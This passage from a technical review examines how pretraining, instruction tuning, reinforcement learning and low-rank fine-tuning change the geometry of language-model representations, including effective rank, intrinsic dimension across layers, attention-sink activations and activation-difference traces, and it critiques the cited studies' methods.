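Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model, in which the features are a linear function of the input. Let $F$ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training examples, and let $W$ be the output weights, which turn features into one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into a matrix $P$ of predicted probabilities, and $Y$ has a 1 for each correct token and 0 elsewhere. The inputs are mutually perpendicular, so training on one example does not change the features of another. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss then changes the features and weights at the rates

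$$\dot F=\eta\,(Y-P)\,W^\top,\qquad \dot W=\eta\,F^\top(Y-P).$$

If $F^\top F=WW^\top$ at the start, this stays true throughout training, and the two matrices have the same singular values $\sigma_i$. Each of these grows at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_i=\eta\,r_i\,\sigma_i,\qquad r_i=u_i^\top(Y-P)\,v_i,$$

where $u_i$ is a left singular vector of $F$ and $v_i$ the matching right singular vector of $W$. The factor $r_i$ measures how well the remaining errors line up with direction $i$. Frequent tokens contribute more of the errors early on, so the model learns to separate them first.

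Li and colleagues emphasise that large directions grow faster because the rate is proportional to $\sigma_i$. But proportional growth alone does not change the effective rank. Singular values of 3 and 2 give an effective rank of 1.85, and so do 6 and 4. Effective rank falls only if $r_i$ is also larger for the leading direction. For example, if the values grow from 3 and 2 to 6 and 3, it falls to 1.65.

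In the simulation, this happens late in training. The features of frequent tokens separate first, and effective rank rises as the model becomes more confident about those tokens. The features of rare tokens separate later. Because there are too few dimensions to give each token its own, the model reuses existing directions, and the largest one grows fastest.

In control simulations, Li and colleagues removed one condition at a time. When all tokens were equally frequent, effective rank kept rising and compression did not occur. The same happened when the model had three dimensions for four tokens, the minimum needed for the equally spaced class means of neural collapse. With squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, effective rank rose and soon levelled off, and the model learned only the most common tokens if the frequencies were skewed.

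The controls show which conditions matter in a small linear model. It is unknown whether the same conditions cause the phases in transformers, because ordinary pretraining always combines skewed token frequencies with far fewer dimensions than tokens. Training a small transformer on an artificial language with equally frequent tokens would be a more direct test.

The prediction for narrow fine-tuning depends on the task. A model that learns to label reviews as positive or negative has two equally common answers and thousands of dimensions, so neither condition holds. If its representation still contracts, neural collapse is a better explanation than this mechanism. When a model is fine-tuned on documents about one subject, both conditions still hold, so the mechanism could continue to operate.

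### Effective rank after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues also measured Tülu-3.1-8B, a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, rose again during direct preference optimization (DPO), and fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Further training can therefore raise or lower effective rank.

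The researchers state that they used FineWeb sequences for all their experiments, although their detailed settings list these inputs only for the pretraining results. If FineWeb was also the input here, the measurements show how Tülu represents ordinary web text, but not how it represents the instructions or mathematics problems in its training data. They therefore provide only half of the two-by-two comparison from the previous section. The rise under supervised fine-tuning contrasts with the sharp fall in the Qwen3 forecasting model's effective rank on Wikipedia text. But Tülu's supervised stage was broad, mixing instructions from several datasets, and its outputs were still text.

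Li and colleagues offer tentative explanations for the rise. They note that the DPO loss has the same form as contrastive losses with one negative example, and that contrastive training also expands the representations of image models. For supervised fine-tuning, they suggest that the model memorises individual instructions, and that the expansion may be evidence of lazy learning. Lazy learning in the strict sense, however, would leave effective rank almost constant.

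To test how sensitive models are to their fine-tuning data, researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Starting from later checkpoints lowered the loss on new conversations of the same kind, but not on conversations from another dataset, AlpacaFarm. The researchers also fine-tuned the checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model compare the two versions. The version fine-tuned on Anthropic's data won 14% of comparisons at first, but only 9% with longer pretraining. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but they had also seen more data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank.

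The fall in rank during reinforcement learning coincided with a narrower range of solutions. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, Li and colleagues estimated pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model had a higher pass@16 than the DPO version but a lower pass@256.

Such a reversal can occur when a model becomes reliable on some problems and stops finding solutions to others. Suppose one model solves each of half the problems with 50% probability per attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass rate is about 50% with either 16 or 256 attempts. A second model that solves every problem with 2% probability per attempt has a pass rate of 28% with 16 attempts and 99% with 256.

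Li and colleagues suggest that the compression may explain the loss of diversity. Their data cannot confirm this, because they studied a single model and its three training stages differ in data, objective and order. The reward could also have reduced diversity by favouring a few reliable solutions, and lowered the effective rank as a side effect.

### Keeping or removing the leading components

Li and colleagues tested whether the leading components hold most of what a model needs. If they do, a fall in effective rank would be harmless as long as those components survived. The test removed the top 10 or 50 components and, separately, kept only those components. The table gives the resulting accuracy on SciQ, where guessing among the four options scores 0.25 on average.

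| Model | Only top 10 | Only top 50 | Without top 10 | Without top 50 | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.838 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

Every model scored below chance with only the top 10 components. Removing the top 10 or 50 components changed accuracy by at most about 0.01, and sometimes improved it. The highest-variance directions were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for this task, as one would expect if features can be read from low-variance directions.

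Part of the contrast arises because the two tests remove very different numbers of directions. Pythia-6.9B's representations have 4,096 coordinates, so keeping 10 components removes 4,086 directions, while the opposite test removes only 10. The results also don't include a comparison with random directions. If keeping 10 random directions gave results as bad as keeping the top 10, the first test would show only that 10 directions are too few.

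The leading components may also matter more for other tasks. A multiple-choice answer depends on differences between the options, so a direction that makes all four more or less likely by the same amount has no effect on it. Li and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, but it does show that the amount of variance a component explains is a poor predictor of how much a model's performance would drop without it.

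### How dimension changes between layers

Intrinsic dimension also changes from layer to layer within a single model. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured this, mainly in models of proteins and images, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, an early systematic study of large transformers. They averaged each sequence's activations over all positions and applied TwoNN at every layer. In ESM-2, a family of protein models, the dimension rose to a peak of about 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, depending on the model's size. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there through most of the remaining layers and rose again at the end. The image models had a similar early peak, followed by a shallower dip to about 22.

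In both kinds of model, the low-dimensional layers after the peak were the best source of abstract information, such as the class of an image or the distant evolutionary relatives of a protein. Dimension rises again at the end of the protein models because the last layers have to recover the hidden parts of the input and return to a representation similar to it.

In text models, intrinsic dimension varies across layers in a different pattern. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They used 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a broad web corpus, and estimated the dimension of the last token's activations with the more noise-resistant extension of TwoNN. The estimates were on the order of 10, although each activation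 had 4,096 coordinates. The dimension peaked between about layers 6 and 20 of 32 in four of the models, and later, at around layers 17 to 23, in OPT-6.7B. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the final layer.

Here, probes began to do well on questions about grammar and meaning at the peak in intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that language models first process meaning in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. So neither a high nor a low intrinsic dimension is a general sign of a useful layer.

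When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the same corpora, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Shuffled text is less predictable but has little structure for the model to extract. So a model can show a low dimension on unfamiliar input because it extracts little from that input. The original Qwen3 received time series as strings of unrelated tokens, and its low effective rank on them may have a similar cause, although effective rank is a different measure.

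Over Pythia's pretraining, intrinsic dimension rose in all layers until the final checkpoint. In the same family of models, Li and colleagues found that effective rank fell in the last phase. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used texts of different lengths, but the two measures capture different properties and can move in opposite directions. The end of pretraining therefore compresses the variance spectrum but may not reduce the number of free coordinates.

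Later studies have found similar peaks. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, report that layers with higher intrinsic dimension also tend to better predict brain activity in people listening to language. As training continues, the first phase of processing takes up fewer layers.

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) measured intrinsic dimension in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions, again using the last token. Each transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The intrinsic dimension of the feed-forward outputs, which are added to the stream, rose across the layers, peaked and then fell clearly. In the residual stream itself, it changed more gradually. For most models, the peak came close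 to the layer where a confident answer first appeared.

The fall in dimension in the late layers occurred without any fine-tuning on the questions. A fine-tuned model with a low late-layer dimension on multiple-choice questions may therefore have inherited much of that fall from its base model. Examples in the prompt made the changes in dimension steeper, so a comparison between two models also has to use the same number of examples for both.

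### Very large activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the activation are far larger than the rest, most often at the first token. They occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention although they have little meaning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tracks the large values by taking the largest absolute value entering each layer and averaging over the layers.

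A single large activation can make thousands of others look almost one-dimensional. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove this for the matrix $X$ of all activations in one sequence. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest squared singular value is at least the squared length of all activations projected onto any one direction. Choosing the first token's direction gives

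$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations line up with the first. The leading direction's share of the total is therefore at least $M/(M+R)$.

Suppose a sequence has 512 tokens and the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then $M/(M+R)$ is about 0.95, and the exponential of the entropy is at most about 1.6, even if the other 511 activations are mutually perpendicular.

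The effect is as strong in real models. Across six models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, the first token's activation became thousands of times longer in the early layers, and the entropy of the matrix of token activations dropped at the same layers. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in Llama-3-8B, that token's activation stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the large activation builds up in several stages, they had to remove the contributions from every stage to eliminate the compression.

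These results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues, who found the highest intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of the same two models, because the two studies measured different sets of points. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed the entropy over all tokens of one sequence, including the first, and did not subtract the mean. Cheng and colleagues compared only the last tokens of thousands of sequences, which excluded the first token. The representations in a middle layer can therefore look nearly one-dimensional across the tokens of one text, even if their intrinsic dimension across many texts is higher than in any other layer.

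When every sequence begins with the same start marker, the marker's activation is identical for every input and carries no information about the text. It can still be important to how the model works, because attention heads can attend to the marker, which contributes almost nothing to their output, and so leave the other activations nearly unchanged. The start marker's lack of information does not establish how much information large coordinates carry at other positions.

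A large coordinate affects the variance spectrum only if it varies. A large constant coordinate adds to the shared mean, which makes a representation look anisotropic but does not lower its dimension. If a varying coordinate dominates the spectrum, fine-tuning could change the participation ratio only by rescaling that coordinate, with the rest of the representation unchanged. Reporting the result both with and without the largest coordinates and the first token reveals such cases.

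### Linearity between layers

Transformers are also linear in a sense that has little to do with the linear representation hypothesis. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024), the researchers tested how well a linear map predicts one layer's activations from those of the layer before. With $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ as the centred activations of the two layers, each scaled to a total size of 1, their score is

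$$1-\min_A\lVert\tilde XA-\tilde Y\rVert_F^2.$$

The score was close to 0.99 in models such as GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM, largely because each layer adds its output to the running sum. If that output is a tenth as large as the activation, the score is still 0.99 even when no linear map can predict any of the output. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the previous activation and tested only what the layer had added, the score was much lower.

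A high score between neighbouring layers also does not make the whole network linear, because small non-linear contributions can accumulate. If each of 32 layers adds a new, uncorrelated contribution of the size in this example, together they make up about a quarter of the final variance.

A high score also does not show that features are directions. A layer that only rotates its input has a score of 1, but if the input represents the weekdays as a circle, so does the output. Conversely, a nonlinear step can produce a linear feature. For example, a layer can compute the colour of an Othello disc by multiplying two features, whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and which player is to move, and write the result along a single new direction.

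Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on three yes-or-no classification tasks and on predicting which responses people prefer. Fine-tuning made what the layers add more linear in all 28 cases, raising the linearity score by 0.004 to 0.38. Neural collapse is one possible reason. If the activations in two successive layers each form two tight clusters, a linear map can take one pair of clusters to the other almost exactly, whatever the layer does to other inputs. The researchers did not measure dimension in these runs. Applying the fitted map to unrelated text would help test the neural collapse explanation, because a map that is accurate only on the two clusters should fail there.

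## Low-rank weight updates and the directions in which fine-tuning moves activations

Developers can teach a language model a new task by training only a few hundred numbers, and a fine-tuned model's activations often stay close to the original ones. Neither fact shows that narrow training compresses representations, because a small or simple change from fine-tuning can leave the activations spread over as many directions as before.

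### Intrinsic dimension in the space of weights

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers one has to train. Let $\theta_0$ be the list of all $D$ pretrained weights. They trained only a short vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, which a fixed random matrix $M$ turned into changes to all the weights:

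$$\theta=\theta_0+Mz.$$

Training starts from $z=0$, which is the pretrained model. The researchers repeated it with values of $d$ from 10 to 10,000 and recorded $d_{90}$, the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. A refined version, which uses some of the $d$ numbers to scale the changes in each layer, gave these results:

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
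| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

MRPC and QQP both involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP has about 363,000. Training roughly 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, to reach the threshold on MRPC.

The threshold applies to the score, not to the improvement from fine-tuning, so it is less demanding than it may sound. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, training in $d_{90}$ dimensions only has to reach 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 50%, that is about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. On the other hand, random projections are a crude way to choose a subspace, so Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true minimum is probably much lower.

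$d_{90}$ depends heavily on pretraining. When the researchers pretrained a new RoBERTa-Base and tested its checkpoints on six tasks, $d_{90}$ fell as pretraining continued. Larger pretrained models also tended to have a lower $d_{90}$. The paper describes pretraining as learning a way to compress tasks. For example, given the pretrained model, 207 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte, are enough to describe the solution to MRPC. Compression here refers to the length of the description of a solution, not to activations.

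A small $d_{90}$ does not even imply a low-rank weight update. With $d=1$, the update to a weight matrix is $zG$, where $z$ is the one trained number and $G$ is a fixed random matrix. A random matrix almost always has full rank, so changing $z$ can move a layer's output in every direction. Training can adjust the weights in only $d$ independent ways, whereas the dimension of a representation describes how activations vary between inputs after training.

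### A rank-8 update in a layer with 4,096 coordinates

Low-rank adaptation restricts the rank directly. The method, which *LoRA* (2021) proposed, freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update:

$$h'=Wx+BAx.$$

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and gives 4,096 as an example of a layer's width. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

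The matrix $A$ reduces each input to 8 numbers, and $B$ uses these to weight its 8 columns. The change $BAx$ therefore always lies in the same 8-dimensional subspace, whatever the input. The activation $h'$ does not have to lie there, because it still includes $Wx$. For any direction $u$ perpendicular to the columns of $B$,

$$u^\top h'=u^\top Wx,$$

so the variance along the other 4,088 directions is exactly the same as before. If the original activations varied in all 4,096 directions, the new ones vary in at least 4,088 and usually in all 4,096.

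As with the rank-one update in the first section, the participation ratio can still fall sharply if the update greatly increases the variance along a few directions. Removing a few directions has much less effect. If all 4,096 directions start with equal variance, removing eight lowers the participation ratio only to 4,088.

The limit of eight directions applies to a single layer whose inputs stay the same. Later layers can spread a change over many more directions. For example, suppose an update shifts every activation by the same vector, which pushes each of 1,000 neurons in the next layer up or down by 1. A neuron that is switched off outputs zero and does not pass the push on. If each neuron is on for a random half of the inputs, independently of the others, half of the squared size of the resulting changes comes from a shift that all inputs share, and the other half varies equally along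 all 1,000 directions. Developers also usually adapt many layers at once, which adds more directions.

The number of trained parameters can be smaller still. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, replaced $BA$ with

$$U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the largest singular directions of $W$ and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and obtained these accuracies:

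| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs more parameters than training with a right-or-wrong reward because it trains the model to reproduce every token of the example solutions, including details irrelevant to the answer. The reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. So the number of parameters needed depends on the training method, even when the model and the problems are the same.

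The size of the gain is less certain. Elsewhere in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so some of the improvement from 76% may come from learning the expected format. The researchers also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They did not measure the dimension of the activations.

### Wrappers around existing abilities

Such small updates may be enough because the pretrained model can already do most of what the new task requires. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) proposed that fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper", a small, localised transformation of an existing ability.

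In their main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some runs, the fine-tuning strings always contained one more b than a, so a model could solve the task by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning, some models could no longer count a's correctly. But when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to improve performance on the original task, the models counted a's again and became worse at the new task. Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers.

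The researchers also trained models on simple children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After one of the fine-tuning methods, 12% of the stories still had a twist, and 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists raised the share to 56%. The same 30 steps raised it from 12% to 31% in a model whose pretraining data contained no twists.

A model can therefore lose a behaviour while keeping most of what it needs to produce it. This may also apply to the Qwen3 forecasting model, whose text predictions worsened as its effective rank on text fell. But the evidence for wrappers was clearest at low learning rates. At a higher rate, the probes sometimes became less accurate, and the attention patterns changed in some runs.

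Jain and colleagues did not measure dimension, and a wrapper does not necessarily change it. For example, a wrapper that adds one to every count leaves the variance of the counts unchanged.

### Similar activations and different sparse codes

Comparing activations from the original and fine-tuned models on the same text shows more directly what fine-tuning changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) made this comparison for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and 1,152 numbers in each activation. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The tool-calling run used 50 training examples, and the other three used 2,000 each.

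The average cosine similarity between a token's activations before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.960 in every task and at every layer measured. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, with a dictionary of 262,144 directions. The resulting codes, which list how strongly each dictionary direction is active, differed much more. For MultiNLI, the similarities at the end of training were:

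| Layer | Activations | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that the model's features change substantially even though its activations remain stable. That may be true, but part of the gap between the two measures could come from how they work.

A large shared mean can keep the cosine similarity high, as in tests of isotropy. Suppose the squared length of the mean is 24 times that of the part that varies between tokens. If fine-tuning replaced the whole varying part with an unrelated one of the same size, the cosine similarity would still be about $24/25=0.96$. The similarity between unrelated tokens would therefore be a useful comparison, but the paper does not report it. Even without a large mean, the difference between two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 is 28% as long as either vector.

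The sparse autoencoder, by contrast, can exaggerate small changes. It subtracts a fixed vector from each activation, which may remove much of the shared mean, and it sets every entry of the code below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 1, an entry that falls from 1.05 to 0.95 becomes 0. To check how much this matters, one could add random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations and measure how much the codes change.

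Neither similarity measures compression. Rotating all the activations together can make the similarity low without changing their dimension, and shrinking a few weak directions can reduce the dimension while the similarity stays close to 1.

Chopra also calculated the principal components of the activation differences, after subtracting their mean. The first component held the following shares of the variance:

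| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 78.7% | 32.6% |
| School mathematics | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 20.3% |
| Calling tools | 74.8% | 17.7% |

For MultiNLI, the share at layer 7 means that the participation ratio of the differences is at most 1.6. At layer 22, the ratio could be as high as 9, or about 34 for school mathematics. The change is therefore close to one-dimensional in an early layer and may be much more spread out in a late one. This is consistent with later layers spreading a simple change over more directions, but these runs trained all the weights, so the late layers also changed directly.

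The early-layer results may contain an artefact. The paper does not mention leaving out the first token, whose activation is very large in many models. Even a small relative change at that position could produce a dominant component.

The paper's further claim that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly has weak support. It is based on 30 features that switched on or off at layer 7, compared with 10 at layer 22. But the method selects ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these counts represent only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

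### Medical models

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared medical models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families with the models they were fine-tuned from. They ran 100 million tokens of medical articles through each model and recorded which feed-forward neurons were active. The original and medical models had very similar patterns of active neurons and very similar weights. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changed only a small part of the representational space.

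This supports the view that fine-tuned models reuse most of the pretrained neurons. It is weaker evidence about the geometry of the activations, because the comparison does not measure how strongly each neuron is active. Fine-tuning could make one group of neurons ten times more active and concentrate the variance there without changing which neurons are active.

Small changes in the weights can also have large effects. Tanwar and colleagues removed the weight changes from fine-tuning, represented as "tuning vectors", from the medical models. Average accuracy on medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3% in the Llama-based model, but only from 80.2% to 74.4% in the Qwen-based model and from 79.3% to 78.9% in the Phi-based model. The similarity of the weights does not explain why the Llama-based model depended so much more on the update than the others.

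### A shift shared by all inputs

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines the average difference, the part of the change that Chopra subtracted. As the first section described, researchers can identify the subject of the fine-tuning from this average even when they compute it on unrelated text. The study covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

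The researchers used a method called Patchscope to interpret the average difference at the middle layer. They inserted the difference into the model as it processed a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also steered each model by adding a multiple of the difference at every token. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling returns.

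To test how informative these results were, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send up to five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. On the more specific details of the training, the agent's answers received a high grade for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them. Another language model graded the answers.

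Recognising the subject in a direction does not show that the fine-tuned model uses it. The researchers tested this by replacing the fine-tuned activation with the original one along the average difference $\bar\delta$ and leaving every other direction unchanged:

$$\tilde h=P h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

In three models trained on false facts, removing the shift in activations caused by fine-tuning increased the loss on the fine-tuning documents. Replacing the activations along the difference between two random tokens' activations had much less effect. On general text, removing the shift lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. In the Gemma model, the loss on general text rose slightly, about as much as with the random directions.

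The learned behaviour therefore depends partly on a single direction. The experiment does not show that the whole behaviour depends on that direction, because it left the fine-tuned activations unchanged along all other directions. The steering experiment does not show this either, because it used the largest multiple of the difference that still produced coherent text, which may be far more than fine-tuning adds.

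This result supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the direction has a recognisable meaning and changing the activation along it changes the model's output. But it provides little evidence about compression, since a shift shared by all texts does not change the variance spectrum. The model can acquire a behaviour that depends on this direction while the rest of its representation keeps its dimension. The study did not measure whether the dimension stayed the same in these models.

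The narrowness of the data appears to cause the shift. If every training document is about cake baking, the model can lower its loss by always representing that subject, whatever the input. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and mixing ordinary web text into the narrow training data weakened the traces, even at one web text for every ten training documents. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was too low to count as identifying the subject. The mixture also made some models learn the false facts less well, most clearly a small Llama model.

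### Large directions that harm the task

The largest directions in a weight update are not necessarily the most useful, though researchers often rank directions by size. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) studies how far a LoRA update can be compressed before it loses its effect. Here "compress" means storing the update in a smaller file, not reducing the dimension of a representation.

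The numerical accuracy of a compressed weight update was a poor guide to how well it preserved the effect of fine-tuning. On Mistral-7B, two compressed versions of the same update took up almost equal space, about one bit per value. The version with the smaller error in the weights (0.54 compared with 0.56, relative to the update's size) retained 3% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while the other retained 86%. The first version had dropped some matrix rows that mattered for the task, although removing them added little numerical error. The effect of a change also depends on its position in the network. Weight updates were about equally large in all layers, but the relative shift in the hidden states grew towards the output.

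To create an update with both useful and harmful parts, the researchers fine-tuned models on 32,000 mathematics examples with corrupted explanations. Each question kept its correct final answer but received the worked solution to a different question. They then split the rank-16 update to each weight matrix into its singular directions,

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{16}s_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_{16},$$

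and tested every consecutive group of directions. In Qwen2.5 models, the leading directions were strongly harmful, a middle group improved accuracy and the last ones had little effect. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The original model solved 25.0% of the test problems. Groups that included the first direction averaged 24.0%, while groups starting between the second and ninth directions averaged 28.7% to 31.8%.

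Further tests on Qwen2.5-7B show that the useful and harmful parts do not separate neatly. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K with different parts of the corrupted update:

| Part of the update applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.6% |
| All 16 directions | 23.8% |
| All except the first | 30.9% |
| Only the first | 42.8% |
| Only the first, stored at one bit per value | 83.2% |
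| A random rank-one projection | 80.1% |

Removing the first direction recovers little of the lost accuracy, so it is not the only source of harm. Storing this direction at one bit per value, which also shrinks it, raises accuracy above that of the original model. David and colleagues found that shrinking the full-precision version recovers most of the same accuracy, so the direction is not harmful at every strength.

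They explain this with a quadratic approximation. If one applies a fraction $\alpha$ of an update, the change in performance is roughly

$$g\alpha-\tfrac12c\alpha^2,$$

where $g$ is the initial benefit and $c$ measures how quickly further movement becomes harmful. With $g=1$ and $c=4$, performance is best at a quarter of the update, returns to its original level at half and is worse than the original at full strength. The same can happen separately along each direction, so a large direction may be harmful because training moved the model too far along it.

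The study did not compare these weight directions with the principal components of the activations. In both weights and activations, however, a direction's size is a poor measure of its relevance, as Li and colleagues found for activations when they removed the leading components. David and colleagues corrupted their data on purpose and leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning errors have the same structure.
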